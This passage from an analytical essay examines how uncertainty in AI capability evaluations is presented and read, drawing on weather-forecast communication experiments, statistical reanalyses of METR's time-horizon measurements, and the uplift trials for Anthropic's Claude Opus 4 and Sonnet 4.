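These figures come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among students who first saw forecasts with twice the average error, the format had no significant effect, and their decisions remained worse even after the forecasts improved. If readers of AI evaluations react the same way, a developer whose first published percentiles are far off may gain little by publishing better ones later.

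Students probably ignored the recommendation because it often seemed wrong. In the more accurate set of 60 forecasts, the system advised salting 42 times, and the roads froze on only 17 of those nights. The advice was still good, since salting 42 times cost $42,000 and 17 penalties would have cost $102,000. On average, though, students followed it for only three days. People could lose patience in the same way with a committee that holds back every model with more than a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold, because many of those models will turn out to be below it.

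LeClerc tried explaining the recommendation to another 169 students, either by showing the arithmetic behind the 17% rule or by describing why it pays off in the long run. Neither explanation improved average decision quality or trust. In a third experiment, with 178 students, one group got both the recommendation and the probability. Its average expected cost was $1,034 a day, compared with $1,121 for a group that saw only the temperature.

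Seeing the probability behind advice may not make people more likely to follow it. No group in the third experiment saw the probability without the advice, so the whole effect may have come from the probability alone. When the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, students given both still went against the system's advice and left the roads unsalted 60% of the time, compared with 55% in the comparison group.

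Few students worked out the right cut-off. Of the 155 in the first experiment who saw a probability or frequency, only two reported comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who described a cut-off put it at around 30% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. An exceedance probability is therefore most useful to a reader who already has a cut-off, and a release committee should not expect to work out the right one from the probability alone.

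### One very cold night

In a separate experiment with 294 students, LeClerc added a rare event. One night had a real chance of reaching 0°F or below, too cold for ordinary salt to work. A special treatment cost $2,000 and would prevent a $12,000 penalty if the cold came, so it was worth buying when the chance was 17% or more. Some students saw odds instead of probabilities, for instance that the odds of extreme cold were 9.5 times higher than on a typical winter night. The last three columns show the share of each group that bought the treatment.

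| Chance of 0°F or below | Forecast low | Temperature only | With probability | With relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6°F | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 5°F | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 3°F | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 2°F | 83% | 29% | 91% |

The students with probabilities again made the best decisions on ordinary nights, but on the night that mattered most they did much worse than students who knew only the forecast temperature. Each figure in the table comes from about two dozen students making one decision each, but the gap at 24% and 31% is too large to dismiss.

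A forecast of 3°F looks dangerously close to zero, while a 24% chance of falling below zero may sound unlikely. This is a point in favour of Raftery's percentile. If the possible temperatures followed a bell curve, the 17th percentile on the 24% night would have been about −1°F, which is below the threshold. A student given that number would not have had to judge whether 24% was a high chance. LeClerc did not test such a percentile, so its advantage here is a guess.

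Relative odds got more students to act, but they also led 41% to buy the treatment when it was not worth the money. They would also be hard to use for catastrophic AI harm, because nobody has a long record of typical years to compare with. A developer could compare a new model with the previous one instead, but "ten times the risk" sounds alarming even when both risks are tiny.

People sometimes overreact to low probabilities. In a wind-forecasting experiment reported by Pyles and Hunt, participants tended to post too many advisories when strong winds were unlikely. Still, the benefit of showing probabilities often seems weakest when they are low. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), by Joslyn and Sonia Savelli, reviews two studies of tornado warnings. In both, maps of probabilities prompted more protective action than a conventional warning area, but mainly where the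 chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, and catastrophic risks from AI warrant action at far lower probabilities.

### "Cannot rule out"

Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and colleagues (2009), in *The effects of wording on the understanding and use of uncertainty information*, asked people to post an advisory if they expected winds above 20 knots. Some read the chance that the wind would be above a given speed, and others read the chance that it would be below that speed. The two versions were mathematically equivalent, but Raftery reports, without giving error rates, that people who read the second made "far more errors".

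Joslyn describes a second version of the task in the Social Science Research Council's *Improving Extreme Weather Communication with Cognitive Psychology*. People now had to post a freeze warning if they expected temperatures below 32°F, and the result reversed. They understood "less than" better, and with "greater than" they behaved as though the forecast meant the opposite. Their understanding depended on whether the wording matched the event they were watching for, not on the word "below" itself. Whether the forecast used percentages or frequencies made little difference.

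Capability thresholds resemble the wind advisory because a company must act if a model is above them. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, a system card should therefore give the 11% chance that the true rate is above 40%, not the 89% chance that it is below. The phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used about Astra in August, suits this decision badly. It means the company has not shown that the model is below the threshold, so readers must work through two negatives to see that it may be above. "Can rule out" is easier to follow, but it also describes the event that requires no action.

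"Can rule out" and "cannot rule out" don't tell readers how probable a capability is. A developer that rules out a capability only when its probability is below 5% would say it "cannot rule out" one with a 6% chance of being present, while a developer with a 20% cut-off would say it "can rule out" one with a 19% chance. The second developer's model would get the more reassuring description even though it is more likely to have the dangerous capability.

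Such phrases do communicate a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. A regulator who reads "cannot rule out" will gather that the company favours precautions, but not how worried it is. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, alone or combined with words, brought readers closer to the intended meaning than words alone.

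A better sentence for a system card would be "There is an 11% chance that the model has reached the threshold, and we require safeguards when that chance is above 5%." It gives the probability that the decision depends on and includes the cut-off, so readers can disagree with the cut-off without distrusting the estimate.

Developers may still have a reason to prefer words to numbers. Collins and Mandel found that using numbers made forecasters more credible when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, but less credible when it proved accurate. Harms judged unlikely usually do not happen, so in most years a company may seem slightly more credible if it wrote "unlikely" than if it wrote "5%".

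### What readers think a range means

A range can help readers even if they could not explain it. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments with intervals that had an 80% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. People who saw the interval were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than people who saw a single temperature. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes. People who see only one number evidently assume a range of their own, which in this case was too wide.

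But many people did not recognise that the interval expressed uncertainty. When Savelli and Joslyn drew it as a bracket around the forecast, 36% of participants took its upper end for the daytime high and its lower end for the nighttime low, despite a prominent key. They call reading an expression of uncertainty as a definite quantity a deterministic construal error. Broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic left the error rate about the same. When they replaced the graphic with text, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

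Professionals make similar errors. In one study covered by Joslyn and Savelli's review, a third of weather forecasters who looked at a map of rain probabilities thought deeper colours meant heavier rain.

This kind of confusion could easily arise with a system card. Readers could take a bar from 20% to 43% to show the lowest and highest scores in repeated runs, or the scores of different versions of the model. SecureBio's range of virology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra did cover different versions. A developer that prints an interval should say in the same sentence what it covers, because readers may never look at the key.

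Readers who know that a range expresses uncertainty may still misunderstand what is uncertain. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, showed people the results of a treatment with either 95% confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about the average, or 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the treatment and overestimated its effect. In a second experiment, stretching the chart's axis to show the full spread of individual outcomes reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations of possible outcomes reduced it more. In further experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty made the same mistake despite their expertise.

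The same confusion could arise in a trial of how much a model helps people. In a hypothetical example, 400 people work without the model and average 50 points on a laboratory task, while another 400 work with it and average 60. Individual scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so the 95% confidence intervals for the averages are about 48.5 to 51.5 and 58.5 to 61.5. A randomly chosen person with the model would beat one without it only 68% of the time, but readers who see the intervals so far apart might suppose that nearly everyone with the model beats nearly everyone without it.

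The confidence intervals also hide what happens among the most capable people, so readers can miss a danger even while overestimating the typical benefit. If a score of 80 marks real danger, the model raises the share of people who reach it from 2.3% to 9.1%. A safety team would care more about that fourfold increase than about the ten-point difference in averages, but could see it only from the spread of individual scores.

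### Catching the bus

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) came closest to testing Raftery's advice directly. In its experiment, 408 people decided when to get to a bus stop, up to 40 times each. They earned coins for time spent at home or at their destination and lost coins for waiting at the stop, and the coins counted towards their pay. After each decision they learned when the bus had come.

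Some participants saw only a predicted arrival time. Others saw one percentile in words, for example that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving seven minutes from now or later. The researchers also tested the 60% and 99% levels and several charts of the full distribution. One was a quantile dotplot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so people can count dots instead of judging areas.

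By the last trial, people with a 50-dot plot made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than people with only the predicted time (95% interval of two to eight points). Their decisions were also more consistent. Results with a single percentile depended on its level. People shown the 60% or 99% level did nearly as well as those with a 20-dot plot, but people shown the 85% level did about as badly as those with no uncertainty information and hardly improved with practice.

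Fernandes and colleagues suggest that someone who has only one percentile cannot adapt it to the costs of a particular trip, which is the objection from decision theory in practical form. They add that people may treat both 85% and 99% as a "high chance". They also warn that 60% and 99% would not necessarily work better than 85% in other settings.

The experiment also weakens the argument from cognitive load. People made quick decisions using fifty dots on a phone-sized display, even though fifty dots are more to take in than one sentence. A 20-dot plot for the 12-of-40 model would have two dots above the 40% threshold, which a reader can see at a glance. Readers in Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) used both a dotplot and the forecaster's stated confidence in the forecast. A developer could similarly plot the success rate and say separately how much it trusts its elicitation.

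Dotplots have limits, though. In another online experiment, on effect sizes, they gave the least biased estimates, but other charts led to the least biased decisions. They are also unsuited to rare catastrophes, because an outcome with a 1% chance would not get one dot out of 20.

### From bus stops to release decisions

None of these experiments used AI evaluations, so applying them to model releases takes judgement. In the bus and road-salt tasks, people made dozens of similar decisions, were told the costs, and saw the result each time. People with the best bus displays improved by about five percentage points over 40 trials. A company that releases six frontier models a year would take almost seven years to make 40 decisions, and it would seldom learn whether a model it held back would have done any harm.

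The forecasts in the road-salt experiments were also calibrated, because LeClerc generated the temperatures from the stated probabilities, so students were right to trust them. Nobody can guarantee that a developer's probability of catastrophe is calibrated, and a format that makes people rely more on a number does harm if the number is inaccurate.

The misreadings probably carry over best to capability evaluations, because people make them at first sight, before feedback could correct them, and because experts made them too. A regulator could also be misled by a mismatched phrase or an unlabelled bar.

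There is less reason to expect the improvement in decisions to carry over. Some of the evidence is mixed even for weather. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) found that more numerate people made better decisions with probabilities, though the probabilities did not substantially impair any group. *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* (2015) reports that uncertainty information was damaging in some cases. The decision about the very cold night was the most like a release decision. Students faced it only once, and those with probabilities did worst.

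Unlike the students, a release committee can take days, consult a statistician and agree on a cut-off before the results arrive. It then only has to check whether an 11% chance exceeds that cut-off. But its members also face pressures that the students didn't, since a delay can cost their company far more than a few dollars.

A developer or regulator could test much of this directly by showing people who review system cards the results of the 12-of-40 and 1-of-8 models. It would randomly assign each reviewer one format: a point score, a 95th percentile, an exceedance probability or a dotplot. Each reviewer would decide whether to require safeguards, given a stated threshold and cut-off. The experimenters could calculate the right answer in advance and would need only one decision from each reviewer.

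## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and few measures of AI capability have had as much public attention. It is relevant to dangerous capabilities because most of the tasks involve software engineering or machine learning, skills that a model would need to automate AI research. METR publishes an interval with each horizon and has released enough data for outsiders to redo the analysis and check what a headline figure leaves out.

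### From timed attempts to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times their attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, not the two and a half an ordinary average would give. The suite METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

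Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that the model's chance of success falls with task length along a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S when length is on a logarithmic scale. For a task of length t the chance is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of 20 counts about four and a half times as much as a single task. Rearranging the formula gives h(1/q − 1)^(1/β) as the horizon for any other success rate q.

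The interval comes from bootstrapping, which estimates how much the result would vary with different data. METR's software draws a random sample of the task families, with repeats allowed, then of the tasks within each family, then of the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample, records the horizon and repeats the process. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the 95% interval. A wide interval therefore means the horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to include.

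A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, corrected the misreading that the model itself works for four hours, along with several others.

### A success rate and a percentile

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and the intervals around them are usually 95%. Readers can easily mix up the two kinds of percentage.

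Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, shows how different they are. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together these imply a slope of about 0.59, from which the formula gives a horizon for every other success rate:

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 120 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
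| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

Only the middle of this table has much data behind it, because METR had no task longer than 30 hours and could not measure success rates near 100%. Still, the table shows that the horizon gets shorter as the required success rate rises.

Unlike a higher success threshold, a higher percentile of uncertainty gives a longer horizon. The 95% interval for the same model's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end is the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped values. On the same set of tasks, the model's "95% horizon" is five minutes and the top of its "95% interval" is 66 hours, nearly 800 times as long.

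Readers need to choose both a success rate and a percentile. The success rate depends on how much a failed attempt harms the person using the model. Kwa points out that some work is not worth automating below a success rate of 98%, while an attacker who can retry easily may accept 20%. The percentile depends on how much risk of underestimating the model the reader will accept. A risk-averse reader worried about attacks that are easy to repeat would want a high percentile of the time horizon at a low success rate, which is close to the opposite of what "95% reliable" suggests.

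### Twelve hours, or anything from 5 to 66

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that METR meant the error bars to be taken seriously, and admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at 12 hours. That is two and a half times the older model's headline figure, but well inside the older model's interval. This doesn't show that the two models were equally capable. They attempted the same tasks, so a sample of easy tasks would have raised both figures, and Kwa notes that the error in a comparison is somewhat smaller than the error in either figure. A change assessor, who wants to know whether a new model is out of line with expectations, needs an interval for the ratio of the two horizons and can't get one from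 the two published intervals.

The intervals are wide because the suite has few long tasks. shash42 (2025), in *how to game the metr plot*, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Because the tasks' subjects are public, a developer could train on similar problems and raise its horizon, perhaps without meaning to. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, gave these counts alongside the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. The counts are useful because they don't depend on the shape of any curve, although the task lengths behind them are often guesses.

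On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also included open-ended tasks, which are harder to place on the same scale. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

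In January, Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon as of the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of around 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these numbers much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. That guess was about tasks like the old ones, and METR has since changed the tasks, so the November results are not a clean test of it. Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score if the tasks used to measure capability change before the outcome is known.

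### A better model with a shorter horizon

The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks but not the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR published a note by the statistician Alexander Barry on how much the curve and other assumptions matter. Barry first discussed an error that METR had just corrected. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

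Failures on the easiest tasks can distort the estimated horizons. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. If the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate and the model manages 90%, the fit is very poor at that point, and the software flattens the whole curve to reduce the error. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Even though this could only improve the model's recorded performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

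Other reasonable choices also changed the figures substantially. Values marked "about" in the table are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
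| Correction for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Barry attributes the drop for unpublished tasks to the small number of tasks, which seems right, since other models' 50% horizons mostly changed by no more than 10%. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, including one where its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Training on the published tasks could also have caused the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

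The correction for task length addresses noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. Barry stresses that the method is shaky, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

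Barry concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon within METR's interval. Every row here does, though 5 hours 20 minutes is barely above the interval's lower bound of 5.3 hours, and two alternative curves with both adjustments gave values slightly below that bound. Nearly all of these changes lower the 50% horizon, whereas sampling error is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. So 12 hours was probably somewhat high, and the upper end of the interval probably was too.

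### Typical tasks and random tasks

The 80% horizon is more sharply disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyses METR's data with item response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams. Each AI model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. METR's formula uses only a task's length, whereas Moss's model lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as they do in practice.

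There are then two ways to define an 80% horizon. One is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The other is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task drawn at random from those of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got 21.1 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR had published about 15 minutes.

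A made-up example shows why the definitions diverge. Suppose a model has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on an average one-hour task. Half of all one-hour tasks are easier and multiply its odds by 12, and the other half are harder and divide them by 12. The model has a 98% chance of success on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, so its success rate on a random one-hour task is about 61%. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success can't go above 100%. If the model instead has even odds on an average task, the two chances are 92% and 8%, which average 50%, so Moss's two definitions agree for the 50% horizon.

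Moss argued that the random task is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figures described the average task and so overstated capability by roughly a factor of ten. In the comments, Kwa replied that METR's method was closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, without calculating an average difficulty for each length. In the invented example, METR would fit its curve to passes and failures that average 61%, so the data already include the variation in difficulty. Barry made the same argument. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method matched either definition cleanly.

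For a later model, apparently Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's horizon estimates as about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 42. Barry's separate model also used random tasks, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that the discrepancy came from tasks whose lengths were guesses. If an expert guesses that an eight-hour task takes two hours, it will look like an extraordinarily hard two-hour task. Moss's analysis would count that error as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the random-task horizon. Barry's analysis excluded tasks with guessed lengths when calculating horizons.

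Barry's explanation is plausible, and it makes 0.8 minutes hard to accept as a description of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. But nobody in the exchange showed that 15 minutes was right either. Competent statisticians working from largely the same results produced 80% horizons that differed more than tenfold, and readers could not have told from the published figure that this was possible. Kwa said the 80% horizon had started out as an afterthought. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers per model, so it can't fit the top of the success curve separately from the middle.

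### An uneven scale

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard. They used the random-task definition of the horizon, in which the horizon for a success rate q is the human time at which the average success rate, over tasks of that length, equals q. They replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and estimated its shape from the data for 26 AI models.

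The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, some of the new 50% estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals accounted for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for error from assuming a straight line.

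Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, rotating until they had predicted every family. One of their measures scores a horizon directly, much as pinball loss scores a percentile. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. Both of their statistical models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The gain is clear only when they pool all the AI models, since the results for most single models are too noisy to distinguish it from zero. For the most capable AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

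If attempts were independent given the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so eight attempts at one task provide far less evidence than attempts at eight separate tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score with no units. Oddly, after rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may thus be an excellent ranking of models by general ability on software tasks, but a less accurate measure of how many minutes of human work each model can do.

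### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, instead included the uncertainty in how long humans take on each task when estimating the horizons. The intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out over the whole suite.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If METR's volunteers were on average faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, by as much as one volunteer typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. Someone who gives up after six hours has still shown that the task can take longer than six hours, and counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people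 often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

This adjustment works in the opposite direction to Barry's correction for noise, which lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. If the two corrections multiply, which nobody has tested, the combined estimate would be about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12. Someone who knew of only one correction would be more confident about the direction of METR's error than the evidence supports.

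### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

METR's data don't support good estimates of two things a regulator might reasonably want to know: how long a task a model can complete almost every time, and how capable it could be in the worst case.

Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A perfect record on 300 independent tasks is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's true success rate is at least 99%, because a model with a 99% rate would solve them all only about 5% of the time. The suite has only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. With the uniform prior from the earlier examples, even 19 successes out of 19 would give a 5th percentile of 86% for the success rate. Running each task eight times wouldn't help much, because the rare kind of task that defeats the model may not be among the 19.

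Covering lengths from one minute to 30 hours would take six bands, each spanning a fourfold range. At 300 tasks per band, that makes 1,800 tasks, about eight times as many as METR had. Kwa describes building tasks and timing people on them as very expensive.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had a broken scoring program or impossible instructions, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero, however capable it was. The same errors would barely change the 50% horizon.

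High percentiles of uncertainty can lie beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of that task. This bound comes from extending a logistic curve past the last data point, and the data don't show that the curve keeps its shape there. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty, which flattened between 2 and 30 minutes, may flatten again or rise steeply among longer tasks. A risk avoider, who looks first at the upper end, would therefore rely on the part of the interval with the least evidence.

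### The trend and the readers it satisfies

METR's answer to much of this criticism is that the trend matters more than any one model's value. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Kwa, the most important numbers were the trend's slope and the date when the trend would reach tasks of one working month.

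An error in one model's horizon has little effect on the doubling time estimated from a long trend. If a trend covers 14 doublings and the last model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true number of doublings is 13 or 15, and the estimated doubling time changes by only about 7%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time at all. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals. Many of the tasks were the same, however, so this was a fairly weak test.

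The slope is less certain than these checks suggest, because most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR systematically overestimated how long these tasks take people, the newest models would get too much credit and progress would look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler raises the similar possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but could not test it with the public data. The slope also depends on how a horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with METR's human volunteers, whose success rate falls as tasks get longer, instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

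Even when the past slope is well estimated, the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Moss fitted four shapes to the data, and all four fitted about equally well. Under steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon would reach one month between March 2028 and May 2029, with 95% probability. Under one form of accelerating growth, the range was March 2027 to October 2028. Under the shape that levels off, the horizon almost never reached one month. Kwa thought that data going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but Moss added the older models and found that the fits still differed little. Each date range comes from a reasonable predictive distribution if its assumed shape is right. The choice of shape is the most important one a forecaster makes, and readers can't infer it from a single percentile.

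For people who follow AI progress over years, METR's defence is mostly convincing. Moss estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months, so a twofold difference in the level of the trend shifts dates by about 4.3 months, which would affect few long-range plans. General assessors are also well served, though more by METR's published data than by its headline figure. That figure is less useful to customers, who want to know whether a model will finish a particular task. Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean they can hand every shorter task to the model.

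Knowing the doubling time precisely helps release committees least, because they have to decide about one model. For example, a hypothetical company might require stronger safeguards if there was more than a 5% chance that a model's 50% horizon exceeded 40 hours, a working week. If we treat the upper half of the interval for Opus 4.6 as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's central estimate of 12 hours gives a 95th percentile of about 50 hours and about an 8% chance of exceeding 40. Barry's noise-corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, with the same spread, gives a 95th percentile of about 32 hours and about a 3% chance. The committee would require the safeguards under the first estimate but not the second, and a precise doubling time would not help it choose between them.

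## Trials that measure how much AI helps people with biology tasks

METR's time horizons measure what a model can do by itself, but the thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people. The most direct test of this is an uplift trial, in which researchers give everyone the same task and randomly assign who can use an AI model. The control group has only ordinary resources, usually the internet.

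Uplift can be expressed as the difference between the groups' results or as their ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between studies that score people differently. But the same ratio can describe very different amounts of help. An uplift of 1.4 times could mean that the success rate rose from 5% to 7%, or from 50% to 70%.

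If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, the sign would be unreliable. If each group has ten people, the model is useless, and everyone has a 5% chance of success, there is still a 24% chance of an infinite ratio.

### A result close to the limit

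In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and the average scores were 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4.

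Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out the dangerous capability, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

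How close it was depends on the "±", which Anthropic did not define. Suppose it is the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 points. Opus 4's true uplift is above 2.8 if its group's true average is more than 2.8 times the control group's. If both averages follow bell curves, the Opus 4 average minus 2.8 times the control average has a mean of 63 − 2.8 × 25 = −7 and a standard deviation of 4.3 × √(1 + 2.8²), or about 12.9. The chance that this difference is positive, and so that the true uplift is above 2.8, is 29%.

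The "±" could instead be a 95% confidence interval for the average, which would make the results less certain:

| Model | Meaning of "±" | 95th percentile of uplift | Chance above 2.8 | Chance above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Standard deviation | 3.6 | 29% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% confidence interval | 4.6 | 36% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard deviation | 2.4 | 1% | under 1% |
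| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% confidence interval | 3.1 | 7% | under 1% |

(A third reading, that the "±" is the standard error itself, is hard to believe. Individual scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points, so most people would have to have scored near 0 or near 100.)

Opus 4's 95th percentile is above 2.8 on both readings of the symbol, so a committee using it would have reached the same decision as Anthropic. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, the decision would depend on which reading is correct. Exact group sizes and individual scores would resolve this and allow better estimates than these bell curves, which are somewhat too narrow for such small groups.

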